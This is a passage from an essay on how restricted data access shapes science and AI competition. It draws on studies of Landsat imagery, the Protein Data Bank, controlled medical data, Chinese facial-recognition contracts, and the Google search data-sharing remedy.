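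Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, collected about 24,000 papers that used or mentioned Landsat. The number published each year barely grew under the private operator, then rose steeply after 1995. Environmental science as a whole showed no such jump. Something other than access might still have changed satellite research in 1995, so they looked for places where the change in access should have mattered more.

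By 1985, some parts of the world had many clear images and others had few, because of clouds and technical faults. A lower price helps researchers most where there are many images to buy. Nagaraj and colleagues therefore divided the Earth's surface into squares about 115 miles across and made the same kind of before-and-after comparison as Williams. They estimate that the number of papers tripled in well-photographed squares relative to the others. The chance that a square had any paper in a given year rose by only about half, so much of the growth must have come from several papers on the same area.

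The new papers came disproportionately from lower-ranked universities and from outside the rich countries. Authors who had never used Landsat before 1995 introduced 3,982 new study locations, compared with 1,965 for established users. They also tended to study places closer to home. One paper from China used the images to study a disease that freshwater snails spread in Sichuan, a subject established Western users might well have ignored.

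These findings about who benefited are less certain than the main result, because they don't rest on the comparison between squares, and Chinese science was growing quickly anyway. The main estimate holds when Nagaraj and colleagues leave out places in China. But the price cut and the permission to share came together, so nobody can tell which had the larger effect. The USGS made the images free in 2008, and *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy* reports a large increase in downloads afterward, although a download is much weaker evidence of useful research than a paper.

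### Clouds and gold

Nagaraj had earlier used gaps in the same archive to study gold exploration. Landsat's designers intended it for farming, but its images also show large geological features that are hard to see from the ground. The satellites photographed some regions soon after the 1972 launch and others up to a decade later, again because of clouds and technical faults.

Nagaraj (2015), in *The Private Impact of Public Maps*, found that companies were almost twice as likely to report a new gold deposit in a region once it had been mapped. As a check, he used cloudiness to predict when each region would get its images, because clouds can delay a photograph but don't affect how much gold is underground. Cloudy regions also tend to have more rain and forest, which make prospecting harder. The before-and-after comparison accounts for this difference as long as companies didn't shift towards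 drier regions at the same time for some other reason.

Small companies' discoveries increased by a factor of 5.8, compared with 1.7 for large companies, which could already pay for aerial surveys. Small companies' share of all discoveries rose from about one in ten to one in four. But in countries with unstable politics or unclear mining rules, the images helped only large companies.

Nagaraj estimates the gain in gold discoveries from Landsat at about $17 million per mapped region over 15 years, or roughly $10 billion for an area the size of the United States. These are rough figures based on the size of the deposits. Some of the gold would presumably have been found later without Landsat, so part of the benefit was finding it sooner.

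The gold study compares regions with and without images, so it is better evidence of what happens when data don't exist or nobody can get them than of what happens when data are expensive.

### What AlphaFold needed

Nobody can compare AlphaFold with a version built without open access to the Protein Data Bank, but its dependence on the archive is easy to trace. The version that won an international prediction contest in 2020 was trained on structures released up to April 2018, 47 years after the archive opened. It also relied on public databases of protein sequences, because comparing related sequences gives clues about which parts of a protein touch.

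The archive's staff estimate that working out a structure costs about $100,000 on average. At that price, replacing today's 260,000 structures would cost $26 billion, and a laboratory that solved one a week would need 5,000 years. A company that started building such a collection in 1971 would also have had to wait decades to learn whether it was worth anything. The archive exists because thousands of laboratories solved the proteins they cared about and then had to deposit the results to get published.

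A much smaller archive might have been enough to train AlphaFold, but a company starting from nothing would not have known which proteins to include or how many it needed. In 2024, Ahdritz and colleagues reported training OpenFold, an open copy of AlphaFold, on random subsets of the data. With about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the training set, the model was nearly as accurate early in training as one that used everything. Ten thousand structures would cost about $1 billion, which a large drug company could afford. But the subsets were random samples from an archive that already covered a great variety of proteins.

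Withholding some data also helped. The contest that demonstrated AlphaFold's accuracy used newly solved protein structures that laboratories had not yet released, so no contestant could have trained on the answers.

### Waiting for approval

Most people who apply for controlled medical data face a different kind of restriction from Celera's. They eventually get the data, but often much later than they wanted.

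The most detailed account is from Treehouse, a childhood cancer project at the University of California, Santa Cruz. It compares a sick child's tumour with more than 11,000 others to look for possible treatments, and nearly all of those samples come from public repositories. *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* (Learned, Durbin and colleagues, 2019) reports that a straightforward approval took two to three months and getting data ready for use took five to six months in all. One request to a Canadian partner took over six months and needed approval from Canada's finance ministry. Another dataset took a year, partly because its holder had moved it to a cloud platform where the analysis could have cost more than $50,000.

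Access controls did not cause all of these delays. In one case, the team waited a few months for permission, downloaded the files and found that they were mislabelled and contained the wrong kind of data. The team then had to apply again for the right dataset. Open archives also contain labelling errors, but a user can find them in an afternoon. Treehouse is also only one team, and it needs an unusually large amount of other people's data.

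Reported waits for data access range from days to years. *Feasibility of whole genome and transcriptome profiling* promises approval in under two days for its cancer data in dbGaP. Getting Korean health insurance records takes about a year, including two to three months waiting for a place in the closed office where researchers have to work, according to *A population-based cohort study of longitudinal change of high-density lipoprotein cholesterol*. In *Attitudes towards data access and sharing health data for research*, one Australian data custodian mentioned delays of over two years. The shorter figures may understate the full wait, because "access times" often count only the wait for approval, not the wait for the data, according to *UK research data resources based on primary care electronic health records*.

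Much of the delay seems to come from a lack of staff. In *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, a survey of access committee members, 71% said committee work was not explicitly part of their job description. More than a third of the committees required every member to help process each request, and 41% required unanimous agreement. Paying a few people to review routine requests could reduce delays without weakening protection.

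Outright rejection is harder to study because rejected applicants rarely write papers about it. *Time and cost of linking administrative datasets for outcomes assessment* reports that researchers following up two medical trials in New Zealand asked eight agencies for records. Seven agreed, and the eighth declined because it lacked the capacity. In Treehouse's one reported refusal, the holder planned to put the data on a platform that wasn't ready yet. Both holders refused for practical reasons, not because they thought the research was dangerous.

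A study that needs data from several holders must also wait for the slowest one. If each of eight agencies independently has a 90% chance of delivering within six months, the chance that all eight do is only 43%.

Security rules can block a researcher's request before a committee sees it. Since January 2025, NIH has required computers that hold dbGaP data to meet a federal security standard. UCSD says in *NIH/NCBI dbGaP Data Access Requests* that it can't approve researchers' requests until their systems comply. A small laboratory that needs one dataset can't spread the cost of compliance over many projects, as a large genomics centre can.

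### Do controls bring in data that would otherwise stay private?

All these comparisons assume that the same data would exist with or without restrictions. If controls persuade more people to contribute, a restricted dataset could be more useful than an open one, which might be smaller or never be created.

Two American experiments had different results. In one, reported by McGuire and colleagues in 2011, 323 people in genetic studies chose how their data would be shared. After a full explanation of the choices, 53% agreed to public release, 33% wanted access limited to approved researchers, and 14% refused to share. If public release had been the only option, the studies could have lost the data of nearly half of the participants.

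Sanderson and colleagues ran a larger experiment, published in 2017, in which 13,000 patients each read about an imaginary biobank with either open or controlled data. About two thirds were willing to join, whichever version they read about. The likely explanation is that people often choose the stricter arrangement when they can compare the two, but don't think much about alternatives when they see only one. The second experiment is a better guide to ordinary recruitment, though only 16% of the patients invited took part, and their answers didn't commit them to joining a real biobank.

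People who distrust a real plan to share their data may opt out. In 2021, the English health service announced that it would collect family doctors' records centrally for research and planning. More than a million people opted out of sharing that summer, and the government postponed the plan and promised to have a secure research platform ready first. The original plan already limited who could use the records, so part of the lesson is that the public has to know about the controls and believe in them. Existing volunteers seem more forgiving, since very few withdrew from UK Biobank after its breach.

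Scientists also want protection, mainly from rivals who might publish first. The Protein Data Bank lets them deposit a structure and keep it confidential for up to a year while they finish their paper. Economists Hill and Stein used the database's records to find teams that had unknowingly worked on the same protein. The team that came second got about a fifth fewer citations, so the fear of being beaten to publication is reasonable, if perhaps exaggerated. GISAID's terms gave similar protection to laboratories that distrusted open databases.

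No one seems to have run a good experiment showing how many more scientists deposit data because of a protected period. But the period certainly slows other scientists' work. Treehouse spent five months looking for the data behind a 2015 paper before learning that its authors were holding the data back for a second paper, which took two years to appear. With a fixed limit, such as the Protein Data Bank's one year, other scientists at least know how long they will have to wait.

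### When restriction costs little, and when it costs much

Controlled access can work fairly smoothly. *The knowledge and reuse practices of researchers utilising government health information assets* surveyed people who had used health data from the Australian state of Victoria. Requesting access was rated easy in 45% of responses and difficult in 27%. The share rating it easy was two thirds when the holder was outside the government and one third when the holder was a government body. The survey doesn't cover people who gave up, but the difference suggests that the holder's procedures matter as well as the sensitivity of the data.

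Access restrictions also do little harm when a close substitute is available or the work can wait. A climate historian can plan around a three-month delay, but three months may be too long for a child with cancer or a laboratory studying a new virus. Doctoral students fall in between, since a six-month wait takes up a sixth of a three-year project. They can plan for a delay they know about, but not for one like UK Biobank's closure, which came without warning.

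Access restrictions usually hurt newcomers more than established groups. *The need to redefine genomic data sharing* used interviews and found that researchers could get human genomes quickly only from open databases or from data that they or their collaborators already had. A scientist at a famous institute can often use both, while one at a small university abroad may have only the open databases. This fits the pattern in the Landsat papers.

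Restricting access probably hinders research most when the best use of the data is one nobody has thought of. Access committees normally ask applicants to state a purpose and judge whether it fits the reasons for collecting the data. If a committee had been set up in 1972 to approve agricultural uses of Landsat, it would have had no obvious reason to admit gold prospectors. The first depositors at the Protein Data Bank could not have listed machine learning among the approved uses. A data holder can reduce this problem by approving people instead of individual projects, as All of Us does, but it will then know less about what they will do with the data.

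## Who can still train powerful models when data is restricted?

Cheaper Landsat images helped newcomers more than established research groups, and restrictions on AI training data probably hurt newcomers more for the same reason. The largest AI companies have old copies of the web, money for licences and a steady supply of data from their own users. Universities and small firms mostly have none of these. But even if every dataset were free, they could not afford the computing needed to build a rival to the best general models.

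Restrictions affect four groups differently. The largest AI companies, such as Google and OpenAI, train general models from scratch. Smaller firms and universities usually fine-tune someone else's model or train a small, specialised one. Some developers, from the Swiss universities behind Apertus to large companies such as Alibaba, publish their models' weights. States rarely train leading models themselves, but they collect data on a scale that few companies can match and can decide who else can use it.

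### Who has the old copies

Blocking crawlers today doesn't affect copies of pages made earlier, and some of those copies are public. A firm founded next year can download Common Crawl's past crawls just as OpenAI can. But a company that has run its own crawler for years may have pages that Common Crawl never collected, and it has no reason to share them.

Newcomers who respect opt-outs can end up with less data than older companies have. Apertus's developers, for example, applied recent opt-outs to old pages as well. A company that trained a model in 2022 had few AI opt-outs to respect, and could use that model to help train later ones. Lawsuits rarely lead companies to destroy copies they already hold, though Anthropic agreed in its settlement to destroy the pirated book files it had downloaded.

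Old copies of web pages also go out of date faster than old copies of genomes, because a person's DNA barely changes. A genome copied in 2020 is still accurate, although the medical record attached to it ends at the date of the copy. A ban on sending genomes across borders therefore has the least effect on institutions that downloaded them before it began.

### Why licences favour large developers

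A licence usually costs the same whether the buyer trains a large or a small model on the text. Suppose a bundle of news, books and forum posts costs $200 million. This figure is invented, but the reported prices of the News Corp, Reddit and New York Times deals total about $130 million a year.

| Training budget | Licence bundle | Licence as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $200 million | 4% |
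| $10 million | $200 million | 2,000% |

The first developer could pay for the bundle by making its training run slightly smaller, but the second would have to raise twenty times its whole training budget before it started. After training, a firm with a billion users could recover the $200 million at 20 cents per user, while a firm with 100,000 users would have to recover $2,000 from each.

A large developer could therefore gain from a rule that makes everyone buy licences, as long as it keeps out enough competitors. That doesn't mean large developers want such a rule, and several have spent years in court defending their right to train without paying.

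The example exaggerates the problem for firms that need only part of the bundle. A company making a tool for pharmacists needs medical journals but not Reddit. Sellers could also set prices that suit small buyers, for example by asking for a share of revenue. At the $5,000 per book that Microsoft reportedly paid HarperCollins, a developer could license 200 books for $1 million. But someone still has to negotiate each deal, and a publisher has little reason to spend a lawyer's time on a customer who wants 200 books.

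Developers who release their model weights may also be charged more for licensed data, or refused it. A publisher that licenses articles to OpenAI can bargain over what the company's products do with them and can refuse to renew, but it has no such control over weights that strangers have downloaded. The developer also earns nothing directly when other people run the model.

Data restrictions on open developers also affect universities and small firms, because many of them start from published weights. A hospital that fine-tunes an openly released model on its own patients' records benefits from trillions of words it could never have collected. If open developers lose access to good text, the hospital's model will probably get worse too, even though nobody has denied the hospital any data.

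### Data that only one company can collect

People who use a chatbot give its developer a record of what they asked, which answers they rejected and, when they ask for code, whether it worked. Developers can train later models on these records where their terms allow it, though they commonly promise business customers not to. Search companies also train on what people click, and Tesla trains on data from its customers' cars. Web opt-outs don't restrict data collected from users this way, so they favor companies with many users.

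Scale matters most for rare cases. If one in every 10 million searches is a certain question, a search engine with 10 billion searches a day sees it about 1,000 times a day and can learn which result people prefer. A rival with a thousandth of the traffic sees it about once a day, so it learns almost nothing about that preference for a long time.

Nobody outside the chatbot companies appears to have measured how much chat records improve the next model. These records show what users want, which is useful for fine-tuning, but they contain much less new information about the world than books or journals. The advantage of holding user data is therefore likely to be greater in search and driving, where user behaviour is much of what the system has to learn.

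### Chinese police video and facial-recognition firms

The best measurement of how privileged data affects AI firms comes from China. Chinese police forces hire private companies to run facial recognition on video from street cameras. A company that wins a contract works with images that no competitor can buy, and may use them, or an algorithm trained on them, to make products for shops and offices.

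In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and matched them with nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They counted each firm's new products in the government's software register and used a neural network to sort them into commercial and government software.

Firms that win contracts are usually older and richer than those that don't, so comparing the two groups would overstate the value of the data. Beraja and colleagues instead compared firms whose first contract was with police in areas with many high-resolution cameras per person to firms that started with police in areas with few. Both groups got a government customer, but the firms working with more cameras probably got much more video. The study then compared how each group's output changed after the first contract, the same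 before-and-after method Williams used for Celera's genes.

Over three years, firms with data-rich contracts released about 1.9 more commercial products than firms with data-poor contracts, an increase of 20.2% over their pre-contract output. The standard error implies a range of roughly 0.8 to 2.9 products. The firms with data-rich contracts also produced 2.9 more products for government, so the commercial gain didn't come from doing less work for the police.

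The two groups had been developing at similar rates before their contracts, which makes it less likely that police in camera-rich areas chose firms that were about to do well. The result also held when Beraja and colleagues accounted for contract size and local wealth, left out Beijing and Shanghai, or looked only at firms working outside their home province.

The extra data were only part of what the firms gained. By the same estimates, a firm released about 5.8 additional commercial products in the three years after even a data-poor contract. Some of that increase may be due to data, since police in areas with few cameras still have some video, but a contract also brings money and experience.

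The study has other limits. Beraja and colleagues counted cameras but did not see what video each firm received, and they counted products without measuring how accurate or profitable they were. The neural network identified each product's intended customer correctly only about 72% of the time. The researchers also warn that giving data to selected firms could discourage others from entering the market, so the selected firms' 20% gain can't be read as the gain for the whole industry. Finally, facial recognition in the 2010s depended unusually heavily on one kind of data that governments had and companies didn't, which isn't true of language models.

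### What this means for restrictions between states

A ban on sending data abroad doesn't stop a rival country from collecting data at home. If the United States stopped all transfers of Americans' face images to China, Chinese firms would still have the street video that helped them in the study. The ban could do more harm to Chinese firms that sell abroad, because a system trained mostly on faces in China may make more mistakes elsewhere. A Chinese laboratory can likewise sequence the genomes of Chinese volunteers, but it needs foreign data to study variants that are rare in China.

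Governments that worry about falling behind can also give their own developers more data. In Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage*, Yang suggests treating government data as public infrastructure, like roads, while keeping basic privacy protections. The article also says facial-recognition firms languished in the United States and Europe while policymakers focused on privacy. The study can't confirm this, because it compared Chinese firms only with one another.

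Beraja and colleagues end by asking whether surveillance states have an advantage in AI, and what that would mean for trade policy. Other countries could restrict imports of those states' products, as the United States has done with connected cars. This reduces the foreign firms' sales but doesn't make their technology worse. Matching China's surveillance at home would probably help some companies, but it would sacrifice the privacy that many data restrictions are meant to protect.

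### The order to share Google's search data

Courts and governments can also force or pay for wider access. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. His remedies, in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), took effect in February 2026 and last six years. They require Google to supply three things to rivals:

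- **Data about its index.** Google must list the pages it knows of, with their addresses, when its crawler first and last saw them, and a spam score.
- **Data about its users.** Google must share, at least twice, the user data behind two of its systems for ranking search results, after measures to protect privacy. It doesn't have to share the algorithms.
- **Search results.** Google must answer some of a rival's queries for it, up to 40% of the rival's US queries in the first year and fewer later.

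None of this is a ready-made training set. The index data contain page addresses but not the text, so a rival still has to fetch each page, and the site can refuse. Google has to provide results only for queries from people in the United States, so a rival can't use a program to collect them in bulk. The user data are more valuable because nobody else can collect them. But the queries a small search engine lacks most are the rare ones, and these are the hardest to anonymise because an unusual search may identify the person who made it.

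Rivals pay only what it costs Google to supply the first two kinds of data. To qualify, a company must compete or plan to compete in search or search advertising, meet security standards, accept audits and pose no risk to US national security. It must prove this every year. Providers of general-purpose chatbots can qualify. The same court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains that chatbots now perform some of the functions of a search engine, and that Google should not be able to extend its dominance to them. But companies may use the data only to serve users through a search engine, search advertisements or a chatbot, so a university could not get the data for research.

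The opinion names Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI as companies that should have no trouble being recertified. Two of the three are large. The order may therefore do more to increase competition among the largest companies than to help a start-up, which would have to satisfy the auditors and pay for its own crawling.

According to PC Gamer's *'People use Google because they want to, not because they’re forced to'*, Google objects that sharing would reveal trade secrets it could never recover, put Americans' privacy at risk and discourage rivals from building their own products. The first objection is sound, because a court that later reverses the order can't make competitors forget what they have learned. The third is weaker, because the limit on search results falls over five years to make rivals build their own systems. By contrast, *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* (Sharma,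 2026) argues that the order supplies only a small part of what a competitive search service needs, and that Google can keep paying to be the default on phones.

Google doesn't appear to have shared any data under the order yet. In May 2026 Mehta refused to suspend the order during the appeal, mainly because sharing was still months away, according to Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case*. Google can ask again when sharing is about to begin. By 30 October he was worried about how long the preparations were taking, according to Koenig (2026), *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*.

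In November the committee of experts overseeing the order told him that Google could supply search results to AI companies while blocking "grounding", in which a chatbot bases its answer on results it has just retrieved (Koenig (2026), *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). If he adopts that limit, chatbots could presumably display Google's results but not use them to write answers, although developers want the results in large part for that purpose.

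The appeals court will hear the case in January 2027 (Perlman, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, 2026). Google wants the whole ruling overturned. It also wants AI companies denied access to the data, arguing that they are already succeeding without help (MacRumors, *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine*, 2026). OpenAI is, but some other companies that might apply for the data are not.

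### European search and health data

Since March 2024, the European Union's Digital Markets Act has required Google to offer competing search engines, on fair terms, anonymised data on queries, rankings and clicks. Google put a dataset on sale, but to protect users it included only queries that at least 30 signed-in people had made over 13 months. DuckDuckGo complained that this left out about 99% of distinct queries, including nearly all the rare ones.

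In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what data Google must share and whether chatbot providers qualify to receive it. Rivals consider the data they have received so far under EU rules nearly useless. The American order is meant to give them better data, but they don't have it yet.

The European Health Data Space could give a broader group of users access to health records, but it won't open to applicants until 2029. National bodies will judge applications by their purpose, so a university could qualify as easily as a drug company. However, the secure platforms for using the records may lack the computing power to train a large model.

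### The Genesis Mission and the National Data Library

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, directs the US Department of Energy to build a platform that combines federal scientific data with AI models and supercomputers. The department runs 17 national laboratories, whose data cover subjects such as particle physics, materials and nuclear fusion. These data would help train a scientific model but are not a substitute for web data.

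Access mostly depends on being a partner or winning an award. The Department of Energy had selected 297 projects by October 2026, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* gives an earlier count of 278 awards to 342 institutions, totaling $250 million, or an average of about $900,000 per award. That would not pay for much training, but winners also get supercomputer time and access to advanced models.

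The department had also partnered with 24 technology companies by early 2026 (FedScoop, *Energy Department unveils Genesis Mission Consortium to spur partnerships*). They include the largest AI developers, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

The platform's first public showing was a recorded video, which disappointed some of the audience. The department has delivered awards, and laboratories have built parts of the platform, but it's harder to tell how much data outside teams are using. Much of the work is unglamorous. AZoM's *American Science Cloud Accelerates Discovery Across Disciplines Using Advanced AI Techniques* describes the storage that one laboratory, Fermilab, provides, and explains that raw measurements often lack the labels needed for training.

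Judd warns that Genesis could reproduce the fragmentation of federal biological data. In 2025, a national commission proposed a single point of access, the Web of Biological Data, but Congress had not created it when Judd wrote in May 2026.

Genesis may also have taken money from other research. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that its director, Darío Gil, disputed claims that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. If the claims are right, some scientists will have gained access to data but lost the grants they needed to use it.

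Britain's National Data Library is at an earlier stage. The government intends it to help researchers and businesses find and use public datasets, and set aside more than £100 million for it in 2025. In January 2026 the government announced the first pilot projects, including work to prepare Met Office weather data and National Archives legal records for AI. It doesn't appear to have published a common rule for who will qualify for access.

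### Is data the real barrier?

Some people argue that restrictions entrench incumbents because large companies can more easily pay the fixed cost of licences, keep copies of data they collected earlier, and gather data from their own users. New restrictions usually come after the largest companies have already trained on the data. The Landsat studies of research papers and gold discoveries support this argument, though neither is about AI.

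Others think data are a weak lever compared with computing and talent. The 2022 scaling formula supports this view for general language models. If a developer divides its computing sensibly between a larger model and more text, then cutting the computing by a factor of k multiplies the part of the error it can reduce by

k^(ab/(a + b)) = k^0.178

where a and b are the exponents for model size and data. A $10 million budget buys about a five-hundredth of the computing that $5 billion does. That makes the reducible error about three times as large, even with unlimited free text. By comparison, halving the data for a model like Chinchilla raised it by only 14%. Skilled engineers probably widen the gap, because people who know how to train across thousands of chips tend to work where the chips are.

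This comparison assumes that both developers pay the same for computing and that all text is equally useful. The second assumption fails for specialised models. A university can easily afford to fine-tune a model on 5,000 brain scans, but more computing can't replace the scans if a hospital refuses to share them. Restrictions can even favour a small organisation that owns unusual data, such as Basecamp Research's protein sequences.

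Whether opening data helps smaller developers compete depends on the model. Access to all the world's text would not let a university match OpenAI, but access to a good medical dataset could let it build the best model for a particular disease. People who dismiss data restrictions because of the first case overlook most of the AI that universities and small firms build.

### Three restrictions compared

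The table applies these arguments to web opt-outs, a ban on sending human genomes to certain countries, and the proposed tiers for new pathogen data. "Evidence" means that someone has measured or documented the main effect in the cell, though not necessarily its full size. Most cells are based on reasoning, partly because the pathogen tiers don't exist yet.

| Group | Web opt-outs | Border ban on human genomes | Tiered access to new pathogen data |
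|---|---|---|---|
| Largest AI companies | Small loss, because they can buy licences and have old copies and user data (reasoning; nobody has tested models this large) | Little effect on general models; drug projects may need different suppliers or staff (reasoning) | They could afford to meet the security rules, and many would not need the data (reasoning) |
| Smaller firms and universities | Almost no loss of general knowledge in small models, with a possible loss in medicine (evidence) | Institutions in China have lost access to NIH repositories (evidence); the effect on their research is unmeasured | Delays and compliance costs, worst for groups new to a virus (reasoning, from experience with medical data) |
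| Developers of openly released models | Apertus shows that a competent 70-billion-weight model is possible (evidence); licences may be harder to get (reasoning) | Publishing a model is risky if someone could extract genomes from it (reasoning) | ESM3-open and Evo 2 did badly on viruses left out of their training (evidence); older public data would limit the loss (reasoning) |
| States | They can change copyright law or supply public records (reasoning) | A targeted state keeps its own population's data and any old copies (reasoning) | States with advanced laboratories can produce their own data; others would depend on foreign platforms (reasoning) |
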